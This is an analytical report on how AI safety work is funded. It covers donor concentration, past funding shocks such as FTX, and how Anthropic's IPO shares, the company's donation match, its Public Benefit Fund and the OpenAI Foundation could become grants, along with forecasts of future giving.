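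Part of the recent growth in AI safety giving came from a shift between causes. Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, roughly double its 2025 total. AI safety's share has risen from about a third to about half. If the share had stayed the same, AI giving would have doubled instead of nearly tripling. The share can't keep rising at that pace for long, partly because Good Ventures also wants to spend faster on other causes. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, gives this as one reason for Coefficient Giving's renewed support, and KSL reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July.

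### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and up to $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns*. AI safety was only one of its causes. When FTX failed in November, the fund's team resigned and warned that many promised grants might never be paid. Judging by the fund's rate of giving up to August, AI safety lost roughly $60 million a year.

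Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but FTX collapsed in the same year that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports this loss and attributes it to a stock market decline. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks, which include AI. Early the next year it said that it had lifted the pause and set a higher bar for grants. It estimated that only 40% to 70% of its spending in this area over the previous 18 months would have met the new bar. The FTX collapse therefore probably also reduced funding for some organisations that had never received FTX money.

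Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse of FTX. It reports giving individuals $753,162 for career transitions, and it recorded its grants to affected organisations separately. This support helped people through the emergency, but replacing the lost funding took longer. Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 was still below the Future Fund's annual rate, but its 2024 commitments, which it counts more broadly, were well above that rate. The recovery seems to have taken about two years, although the definitions differ too much to give an exact date. Much of the new money came from Open Philanthropy, which was already the largest donor.

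Open Philanthropy's giving was much steadier than its wealth. It recommended over $650 million across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, even though its assets had nearly halved. But its giving grew more slowly than planned. It had aimed to double its 2021 giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025, to about $1.2 billion. It dropped its targets for 2024 and 2025, and directed just over $1 billion in 2025. When a donor spends a small part of its fortune each year, a market crash may only slow the growth of its giving. A donor giving $2 billion a year from about $21 billion has less room to absorb a crash.

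### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced it would stop funding several sub-areas and, by default, not enter any new causes in the near term. It put the cuts at less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. If its grantmaking was close to the $700 million that Berger had expected Open Philanthropy to recommend in 2023, the cuts came to less than $35 million. The foundation said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it still planned to increase its giving in its existing areas.

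One of the areas it left was research on digital minds, or whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the announcement, Moskovitz worried that such work would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He also said that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than capital, and that every extra area used up some of them.

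Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, puts more weight on reputation. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast whose hosts admit it is one-sided, he argues that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he says, projects had to be obviously low-risk to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Moskovitz objected in the forum discussion that people kept reducing his reasons to public relations. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but under either explanation an organisation could lose its funding without its work getting worse.

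Lightcone was one of the organisations that lost support. Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.5 million over two years (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*) and later $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*). Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone at all, according to a statement quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*.

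Donations from elsewhere fairly quickly replaced the lost funding, which was about $1.5 million a year. Lightcone needed $3.1 million in donations to cover its 2025 costs and raised almost exactly that, but it expected to shut down if it couldn't raise at least $1.4 million for 2026.

In October 2025, about 16 months after withdrawing from digital minds research, Good Ventures became open to funding it again. The foundation also became open to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. A projection of total funding would not show any of this, because the total kept growing.

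### The closure of the Meridian Institute

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has received over $10 million from backers that include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over the fund.

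No money seems to have disappeared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024, so applicants waited at least half a year for the announcement, though it's unclear whether the change of manager caused any of the delay.

The closure probably affected the fund's independence more than its budget. A separate organisation used to manage the money, which came partly from AI companies, and now the companies' own association manages it. That matters because the fund pays for evaluations of AI models, including the kind these companies sell.

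### How independent are FAR.AI's five funders?

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the safety and robustness of AI systems, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. FAR.AI says having several funders helps it stay independent and survive changes in the funding environment.

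The five funders overlap, because Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also back the AI Safety Fund, and the five probably didn't give similar amounts. The AI Safety Fund's latest 11 grants average less than $500,000 if their total is close to $5 million, and the 27 grants in Schmidt Sciences' $10 million safety programme average about $370,000. If FAR.AI received a typical grant from each, the two grants would account for less than $1 million of its $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million to all its grantees in 2025, so it probably didn't supply most of the rest. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source of most of the money, although FAR.AI doesn't publish the split.

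Even small funders are useful if they make their own decisions. When Good Ventures leaves an area, Schmidt Sciences doesn't have to follow, and an organisation that both have already investigated can still seek funding from Schmidt Sciences. But a smaller funder would have to increase its grant many times over to replace Coefficient Giving's.

Having five funders offers less protection against a fall in technology shares. The AI companies behind the AI Safety Fund would have less money to give, and the Moskovitz and Schmidt fortunes both come from large technology companies. To judge how diversified its funding is, an organisation should ask each funder where its money comes from and who could stop the grant. It should also work out how many months it could operate without its largest funder.

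### Is a dominant donor a good thing?

A large donor with few layers of approval can move quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A group of smaller donors could have taken months to agree on who would pay what. A large donor can also afford specialist grantmakers, who are scarce, and can support the same organisation for years. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the summer programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's CEO, Alexander Berger, chose this example himself, so it is weak evidence of how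 often such grants succeed.

The best argument for concentration is probably that a large donor can fund unpopular work. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when most people found the topic strange, and it didn't have to persuade a committee of other donors first. Berger told Smith that the safety infrastructure Redwood provides clearly would not exist without philanthropy. That justifies having a wealthy donor who will fund strange ideas, but the field could have several. The digital minds episode also shows how quickly a dominant donor's tolerance for unpopular work can change.

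Concentration can also discourage other donors and critics. Habryka says that Open Philanthropy discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a similar project meant to attract new funders. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more diverse funding, and thought that Good Ventures' position as sole funder made that harder. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, so some of the journalism about Coefficient Giving also depends on its money.

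If more donors all gave through Coefficient Giving, the field would depend less on one couple's fortune, but a single organisation would still choose most of the grants. Berger worries that working with more donors will also tempt the organisation to become more cautious. According to KSL, he told an audience in July 2026 that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role in the new wave of giving.

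The risk that a large donor cuts its funding has little effect on a projection's average. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each year that Coefficient Giving cuts its AI safety budget by a third. If it provides 75% of the field's funding, the expected loss in a given year is 2.5% of the field's funding, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about growth. But the chance of at least one such cut within five years is 41%. An organisation that relies on Coefficient Giving for most of its budget should plan for such a cut when it decides how many people to hire and how much money to keep in reserve.

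## Tracing how AI company shares become grants

A donor large enough to replace Coefficient Giving would most likely have made its fortune from shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Before those shares can become a safety grant, the holder has to own them outright and be free to sell or donate them. Someone then has to sell them, spend the cash rather than keep it invested, and choose AI safety over other causes. Different people control these steps, and most of those people can delay the money or send it elsewhere.

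Anthropic is the best case to follow because it began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to describe its share arrangements in a prospectus. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Nearly all of that sum went to Anthropic, and it isn't charitable money. The listing matters to charities because it created a public market in which donors can eventually sell their shares.

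Anthropic shares, or money from selling them, could reach charities from three sources: employees, whose gifts the company matches; a fund the company owns; and the seven founders.

### Vesting and the company match

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares that vest, or become their property, over their time at the company. Employees who leave early normally lose any unvested shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* explains that the company matches only gifts of vested shares. It matches each donated share with one share for employees whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, and with three for longer-serving employees.

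Suppose an employee who joined in 2023 donates 1,000 vested shares. The company adds 3,000, so the charity receives 4,000 shares, worth $332,000 at the listing price. The same gift from someone who joined in 2025 would bring the charity 2,000 shares, worth $166,000.

About half of the staff take part in the programme. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at a share price of $95. That is about 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share. If a fraction x of the pledged shares is matched at the higher rate of 3 to 1 and the rest at 1 to 1, then 3x + (1 − x) = 2.3, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares belong to longer-serving staff.

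The match depends on employees donating, and so far they have given only a small part of what they pledged. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match the shares that staff donated in August 2026, and in October it paid this with about 28 million shares. TechCrunch's estimated total of $53 billion corresponds to about 560 million shares, so the October payment was about 5% of it.

Investors may eventually complain about the cost of Anthropic's match, but the founders control a majority of votes on most matters, which gives the programme some protection against being ended. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* presents the gifts as a cost to shareholders. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* puts the company's operating loss for the third quarter at $567 million. Without the $2 billion match, Anthropic would probably have reported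 an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Staff also have an unusual reason to pledge, because those who pledge more get more say in how Anthropic is run. The company gives them a special class of shares that carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. It allocates these almost entirely in proportion to the shares each person has pledged to charity, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

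### Selling before the listing

Employees of an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic arranged one in early 2026 through a tender offer, an organised sale to outside investors. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reports that the company lined up $5 billion to $6 billion from buyers, and that current and former employees who had worked there for at least a year could take part.

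Staff sold about $5 billion of shares. Their donor-advised funds (DAFs) sold only about $250 million, or 5% as much. Donors reportedly wanted their DAFs to sell more, but a cap prevented it. The $250 million was for all causes, not just AI safety.

The buyers paid $25.91 a share, according to Protos, so the DAFs sold roughly 9.6 million shares. At the November listing price, those shares would have been worth about $800 million. The donors gave up that gain but had cash to grant about a year before most staff could sell on the open market. Selling early could still have been a good trade if grantees needed the money quickly. Nobody knew in April that the price would triple, and it could have fallen.

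### The lock-up

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the timetable from the prospectus, and *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article written after the listing, gives calendar dates and updated share numbers for the early releases. The main ones are:

| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
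| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027, in four steps | 1.3 billion |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| After the first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3.0 billion |
| After the third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 at the latest | 1.9 billion |

These numbers cover many kinds of shareholders, most of whom have promised nothing to charity. They are also upper limits, since nobody has to sell when a restriction ends.

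Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* adds that they can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

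KSL reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The limit on gifts also delays the company's match, which comes only after the gift. If an employee donates in mid-May and the match takes about two months, as it did after the August gifts, the matching shares would arrive in July. The DAF would then have to sell them and approve a grant. If there are no delays at any stage, a charity could perhaps receive the money in late summer 2027, nine or ten months after the listing.

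### How much the share price matters

Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $97.17. By 23 November it had fallen to $87.64, and onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a low of about $73 later that week. All the promised gifts are in shares, so their value falls in proportion:

| Source of shares | At $95 | At $83 | At $73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | $20 billion | $18 billion |
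| Company match | $53 billion | $46 billion | $41 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | $70 billion | $62 billion |
| Founders' pledge | $128 billion | $112 billion | $99 billion |

The drop in the share price from $83 to $73 reduced the shares' total value by about $30 billion, many times what donors spend on AI safety in a year. But projected grants depend more on the payout rate, which could be anywhere from 1% to 10% a year, than on a 12% fall in the price. Even if the shares lost 90% of their listing value, they would be worth about $25 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would provide more than $1 billion a year for all causes.

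Selling this many shares would affect the price. The table covers about 3 billion shares, three times as many as Anthropic sold at the listing, and onvista estimates that only about a tenth of the company's shares can currently be traded. Charities will also compete with other sellers. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, investors from before the listing paid an average of $11.49 a share, so they could sell at half the listing price and still make several times their money. A charity that wants to sell quickly may therefore have to accept less than the price used in these estimates.

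### From donor-advised fund to grant

Once shares are in a DAF, the donor can't take them back. The provider that runs the account legally controls the money, but normally follows the donor's advice about where to send it. The account can hold cash or shares for years.

Employees' pledges and the match come to about $66 billion at the listing price. If staff donated all of it and the DAFs paid out 5% a year, charities would receive $3.3 billion a year. At 20%, they would receive about $13 billion, but the accounts would shrink quickly unless their investments did well.

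The rate could be high because AI employees expect rapid change and may want to act before it happens. Adam Nash told the Associated Press that he expects them to give faster than earlier generations did, but he runs the DAF provider Daffy, so he has an interest in encouraging that impression. In the same article, the historian Benjamin Soskis sees reasons for urgency but says few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

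Employees who think AI will soon transform the economy may also keep their shares because they expect the price to rise much further. Transformer reported in March that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell. A donor who expects the shares to double may leave them in the DAF for another year even if good grants are available now.

Donors also need time to decide where to give. Many have demanding jobs and little experience of philanthropy, so advisers will probably influence a large share of the grants. Transformer names Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as possible advisers for donors interested in AI safety. Coefficient Giving accepts outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year and lets them choose a fund for a particular cause. Global health and animal welfare charities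 are seeking the same donors. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that relationships with advisers may matter more than knowing Anthropic staff.

A grantee can also refuse the money. METR, which evaluates AI models, doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. If more evaluators adopted METR's policy, the new money would be of little use for independent checks on Anthropic, even if donors wanted to fund them.

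Donors could also avoid organisations whose work threatens their employer. Transformer predicts that groups that want to pause AI development are unlikely to receive much, and that evaluation, alignment research and governance work acceptable to the companies will probably do better. This is not a finding about grants, but it is plausible enough that a campaign group shouldn't assume its funding will grow as fast as the field's.

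### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Canelakes, the prospectus records a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would give $3.5 billion annually across all causes, roughly twice what philanthropists now spend on AI safety.

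But no rule requires the fund to pay out anything in a particular year. It is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, and it doesn't have to follow the US rule that private foundations generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* says Anthropic chose this form so that it could give money directly to groups of people as well as to charities. Anthropic has promised more detail on the fund's governance but hasn't announced a timetable for payments.

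The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the listing price of $83, which would put the next trigger at about $124.50 a share. At that price, the original stake would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. With the extra shares, a 50% rise in the share price would roughly double the fund's value. But the price would have to climb 71% from its late-November low to reach the trigger, and the board could still decide not to add the shares.

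The founders have considerable influence over that decision. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that they hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body set up to protect Anthropic's mission, can elect a majority of the board. Shares held by the fund don't vote. A disagreement among the founders about philanthropy could therefore affect both the fund and their own giving, so a projection shouldn't treat the two as independent sources of money.

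AI safety also has no guaranteed share of the fund. Possible uses reported so far include donations to nonprofits, direct payments and help for workers affected by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* adds that Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Business Today notes that Anthropic considers its own safety and interpretability research (the study of how AI models work internally) part of its business because it has commercial value. The fund is meant for other kinds of projects, so it is a doubtful source of money for technical research similar to Anthropic's own, though it could still support safety work elsewhere.

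### The founders' pledge

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the listing price, an average of $16 billion per founder. In March, Transformer had valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. The pledge's value nearly tripled in eight months without the founders promising a larger percentage.

Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that aren't legally binding. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much they will give at a time or who will receive it. A founder could make part of the pledge binding by moving shares into a DAF or a foundation, even before choosing a charity.

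The lock-up limits how fast the founders can fulfil their pledge. Financial Express reports that they can transfer up to 29% of their covered shares after the first-quarter results, or by mid-May 2027 at the latest. Their combined stake was worth about $140 billion at the listing price, so they could transfer about $41 billion at that point. The rest stays locked until after the third-quarter results or November 2027, so they can't fulfil the whole pledge before then.

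They can make smaller gifts sooner. Chief executive Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in the listing for about $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, and he also sold shares in the tender offer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. These examples show that a founder can have cash to donate long before the lock-up ends, though they don't indicate how much the founders will eventually give to AI safety.

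David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, but that he expects the founders to follow through eventually. A founder could keep the promise in full and still make most of the gifts in the 2040s, too late for someone who needs funding in 2028.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns about 26% of OpenAI, so it doesn't have to wait for employees to vest or donate shares. Its board decides how much to give and to whom. The main obstacle to large payments is that OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so the foundation has to find private buyers or another source of finance to raise cash.

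The Business Times reports that OpenAI has regularly arranged private share sales for its employees, including one of $6.6 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had taken steps towards a stock-market listing, but Anthropic listed first. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in autumn 2026, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, before any dilution from new shares. A listing would give the foundation a larger market in which to sell, although large shareholders usually have to accept a lock-up too.

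The foundation gave about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to give at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. It has pledged $25 billion in total but has set no time frame. The pledge would last 25 years at $1 billion a year, or five years at $5 billion a year, but both time frames are guesses.

Model safety is only one of several purposes. If the foundation approved all of the $130 million in AI resilience grants it was finalising in June, they would be about 13% of the $1 billion, and the resilience programme covers more than model safety. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is about twice as high. Without a published list of the grants, we can't tell from either figure how much cash safety researchers have received.

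### Which promises are binding

Some of the money that looks most certain can't be spent on AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million to Claude Corps (a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits), and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That $40 million supports AI policy, but it is political spending rather than a charitable grant, so it should be counted separately from money for nonprofits.

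| Promise | Amount | How binding it is | Can it fund AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's match for August's staff gifts | $2 billion | Binding: Anthropic has paid it in shares | Yes, if donors choose it |
| Match for future staff gifts | Most of about $53 billion, at $95 a share | Conditional: staff must donate first | Yes, if donors choose it |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion, at $95 a share | Irrevocable only once the shares reach a DAF or charity | Yes, if donors choose it |
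| Public Benefit Fund, first 5% | $70 billion, at $83 a share | Anthropic has contributed the shares but has no deadline to pay out | Possibly; no share reserved for it |
| Public Benefit Fund, later additions | 2% of shares for each 50% rise in value | Not binding: the board decides | Possibly; no share reserved for it |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion, at $83 a share | Not binding: founders can withdraw | Yes, if founders choose it |
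| OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $25 billion | Not binding: no time frame | In part |
| OpenAI Foundation's approved grants | $1 billion | Largely binding, subject to grant terms | In part; much is for other purposes |
| Anthropic's labour-market commitment | $200 million | Announced commitment | No: restricted to AI's effects on work |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | Announced pledge | No: restricted to the fellowship |
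| Bay Area charities | $50 million through 2027 | Announced pledge; first $500,000 granted | No: restricted to local charities |

A projection of grants paid before May 2027 should include little beyond the cash already in employees' DAFs, the proceeds of the small early share releases and whatever the OpenAI Foundation pays out. Employees' gifts could add much more from late summer. The Public Benefit Fund could in principle pay sooner, but assigning its $70 billion to particular years means guessing what Anthropic will decide.

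## Forecasting how much of the new wealth will reach AI safety

Most forecasts of the new money multiply four quantities: the share of a company the donors own, the company's value, how much the donors give each year, and the share of their giving that goes to AI safety. Anthropic's listing has made the first two much easier to check, but the last two are still guesses and together can change the forecast more than tenfold.

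### Ransohoff's estimate for all causes

In May 2026 Ransohoff added up three pools of money. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion and its foundation owned 26%, which gave $220 billion. For Anthropic's founders, she multiplied a $900 billion valuation by 13% ownership and by the 80% they had pledged, which gave about $90 billion. For Anthropic's employees, she started from an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion in their donor-advised funds, made when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate to the $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and she used $60 billion.

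Paying out 10% of the $370 billion total each year gives $37 billion. Her upper figure of about $100 billion assumes that both companies double in value and that donors pay out 15%. The range therefore runs from her central case to an optimistic one and includes no pessimistic case. She describes both figures as what donors would like to spend if they could find enough good things to fund.

Ransohoff considers 10% fairly conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and DAFs 20% to 25%. But those averages are for money already in charitable accounts, whereas the founders still own the shares they have pledged.

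In the discussion Asterisk hosted in July, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving found $400 billion in assets plausible and called 10% "not a crazy assumption", but he thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. He also suspects that the OpenAI Foundation, which is technically a public charity, will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, that payout would be roughly $16 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion the foundation planned to give in the year from March 2026.

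### Chuzeville's model for AI safety

Pierre Chuzeville's scenario model, published in July 2026, starts from similar pools and narrows them in steps. It estimates how much donors can turn into cash, how much of that they move into charitable vehicles, how much those vehicles pay out each year, and what share goes to "strict AI safety". The last step caps spending at what the field could use well. Chuzeville says the result is not a forecast.

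In the base case, $0.41 billion becomes available in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, and the yearly amount then stays about the same until 2035. The jump in 2028 comes from the assumption that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders will both become able to sell large amounts of stock that year. The total includes only money from these two sources.

The model assumes that a much larger share of the founders' wealth than of the foundation's will go to AI safety each year. The foundation's $221.5 billion provides $3.17 billion a year, or 1.4% of its value, while the founders' $78.3 billion provides $3.68 billion, or 4.7%. If the founders paid out 10% of their pledged wealth each year, almost half of their giving would have to go to AI safety to reach 4.7%, which is a high share to assume when they haven't decided who will receive the money.

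Chuzeville thinks the field could spend well only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028. That $0.92 billion is 4.2 times his 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion. From 2028 through 2032, donors would offer $34 billion and the field would use $14 billion, leaving a backlog of about $20 billion. For the field to use that much, its spending limit would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the limit would exceed the available money in 2033.

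The spending limit matters most for the next few years. The money available in 2028 could fall by 86% without changing how much the field spends that year. Even if OpenAI's listing were delayed and its foundation could sell nothing in 2028, the money from the founders alone would be four times the limit.

From 2033 the limit no longer matters, and the result depends on how much donors offer. Because the steps are multiplied together, the one with the widest plausible range affects the result most. Chuzeville calculates that each percentage point of Anthropic the founders own is worth $326 million a year to AI safety, but their ownership is now known to within a point or two. The payout rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10% or more, and the share going to AI safety is probably just as uncertain.

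The limit on how much the field could spend well also depends on the low baseline. By broader definitions, donors are giving $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in 2026, nearly twice the model's limit for 2028. Multiplying Manifund's figure of $0.55 billion for 2025 by the same 4.2 gives a 2028 limit of $2.3 billion. If that limit grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would overtake the available money in 2031, and the backlog would peak at about $9 billion. That peak is probably too low, since a more broadly defined field would also attract more money.

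### Updating the models after Anthropic's listing

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the founders' combined stake in Anthropic at about 10%, less than the 13% Ransohoff assumed. But the company's value rose by more than enough to offset the smaller stake, and it has risen further since the listing. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German market report, gives a record closing price of $126 on 4 December, up from a low of about $73 in late November.

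| Pool, in billions of dollars | Ransohoff, May | Chuzeville, July | Listing price of $83 | 4 December price of $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 222 | 325 | 325 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 90 | 78 | 112 | 170 |
| Anthropic employees and company match | 60 | 11 | 66 | 101 |
| Total | 370 | 311 | 503 | 596 |
| Payout at 10% a year | 37 | 31 | 50 | 60 |

The $325 billion for the OpenAI Foundation is the weakest figure in the last two columns because it depends on a price OpenAI hopes investors will pay. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a report that OpenAI's revenue growth has stalled since September and that its annualised revenue is about 20% below target.

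Putting the listing-price pools into Chuzeville's model, with his other assumptions unchanged, raises the money available in 2028 from $6.84 billion to about $9.9 billion. All of the extra $3 billion would go unspent that year and join the backlog, which would reach about $35 billion by 2032.

His main total also leaves out employees, whose pool is now six times what he assumed. If their money reached AI safety at the same rate as the OpenAI Foundation's, it would add $0.9 billion a year, or $3.1 billion at the founders' rate. Many employees can give most of their shares starting in spring 2027, so some of this money could arrive before the model's big jump in 2028.

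Neither model includes Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The fund's original shares were worth about $107 billion on 4 December. The share price closed that day just above the level at which the board may add more shares.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic's IPO Reveals $156 Billion Philanthropic Plan Tied to Effective Altruism* adds the fund, the employees' pledges and the company match, at $95 a share, to reach $156 billion, and compares this with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. This compares a total sum with an annual amount. At a 5% annual payout, the new money would be about $8 billion a year, or 1.3% of American giving. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, more carefully describes the $156 billion as potential future value that nobody has paid out yet.

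### Does AI safety have a claim on 7% of Anthropic?

In mid-2026, the LessWrong author who put 2026 donations at $1.6 billion estimated what fraction of Anthropic's shares would eventually pay for good AI safety work. The author calls the inputs quick guesses that readers shouldn't defer to.

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Fraction that pays for good AI safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
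| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Investors | 65% | 5% belongs to AI safety donors, who give 70% of it well | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.5%, which the author lowers to 7% |

The listing supports the founders' 10%, but the staff row looks too high. The author assumed staff had pledged 65% of their shares, which would be about 16% of the company. The Straits Times reports that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares will go to public purposes in total. Subtracting 8% for the founders' pledge and 5% for the Public Benefit Fund leaves about 7% for employees' gifts and the company match. The $76 billion estimate for those gifts and the match, at $95 a share, implies only 4% to 5%.

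The author expected a little over a fifth of the pledged shares (14 out of 65) to go to good AI safety work. That fraction of 4% to 7% of the company is 1% to 1.5%, compared with 3.5% in the table, which lowers the total from 7.5% to about 5%. The true figure could be higher, because staff could still give away shares they haven't pledged and the estimate includes nothing from the Public Benefit Fund.

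The investors' row is even harder to check. It implies that AI safety donors own 3.3% of Anthropic as investors, worth about $49 billion at the listing price. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's former stake, which a nonprofit now holds, would account for only about $2 billion of that, and the author doesn't say who holds the rest.

If 7% of the $1.5 trillion goes to AI safety, that is $105 billion. A more cautious estimate, with half the share price and 3% going to AI safety, is $22.5 billion.

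| Case | Value of AI safety's share | Yearly payout at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of $1.5 trillion | $105 billion | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 5% of $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 3% of $0.75 trillion | $22.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |

Even in the cautious case, a 5% payout would add about 70% to what donors give AI safety in 2026. A 1% payout would add only modestly to the field's budget.

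Anyone repeating this calculation needs to know which share count each valuation uses. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the first-day closing price of $97.17 valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion if the count includes shares it has promised but not yet issued, and at $1.27 trillion if it doesn't. The $1.5 trillion valuation at listing includes those shares, but the $1.66 trillion reported on 4 December doesn't, so comparing the two would hide most of the rise in the share price.

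### A prediction market with 13 traders

In Manifold's market *How much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?*, people bet play money on the total by the end of 2030. On 9 May 2026, its 13 traders gave a 32% chance to a total below $1 billion, 39% to between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 29% to more than $10 billion. The median was slightly above $3 billion for all causes combined. Under Ransohoff's assumptions, Anthropic's founders and employees would give about $15 billion every year.

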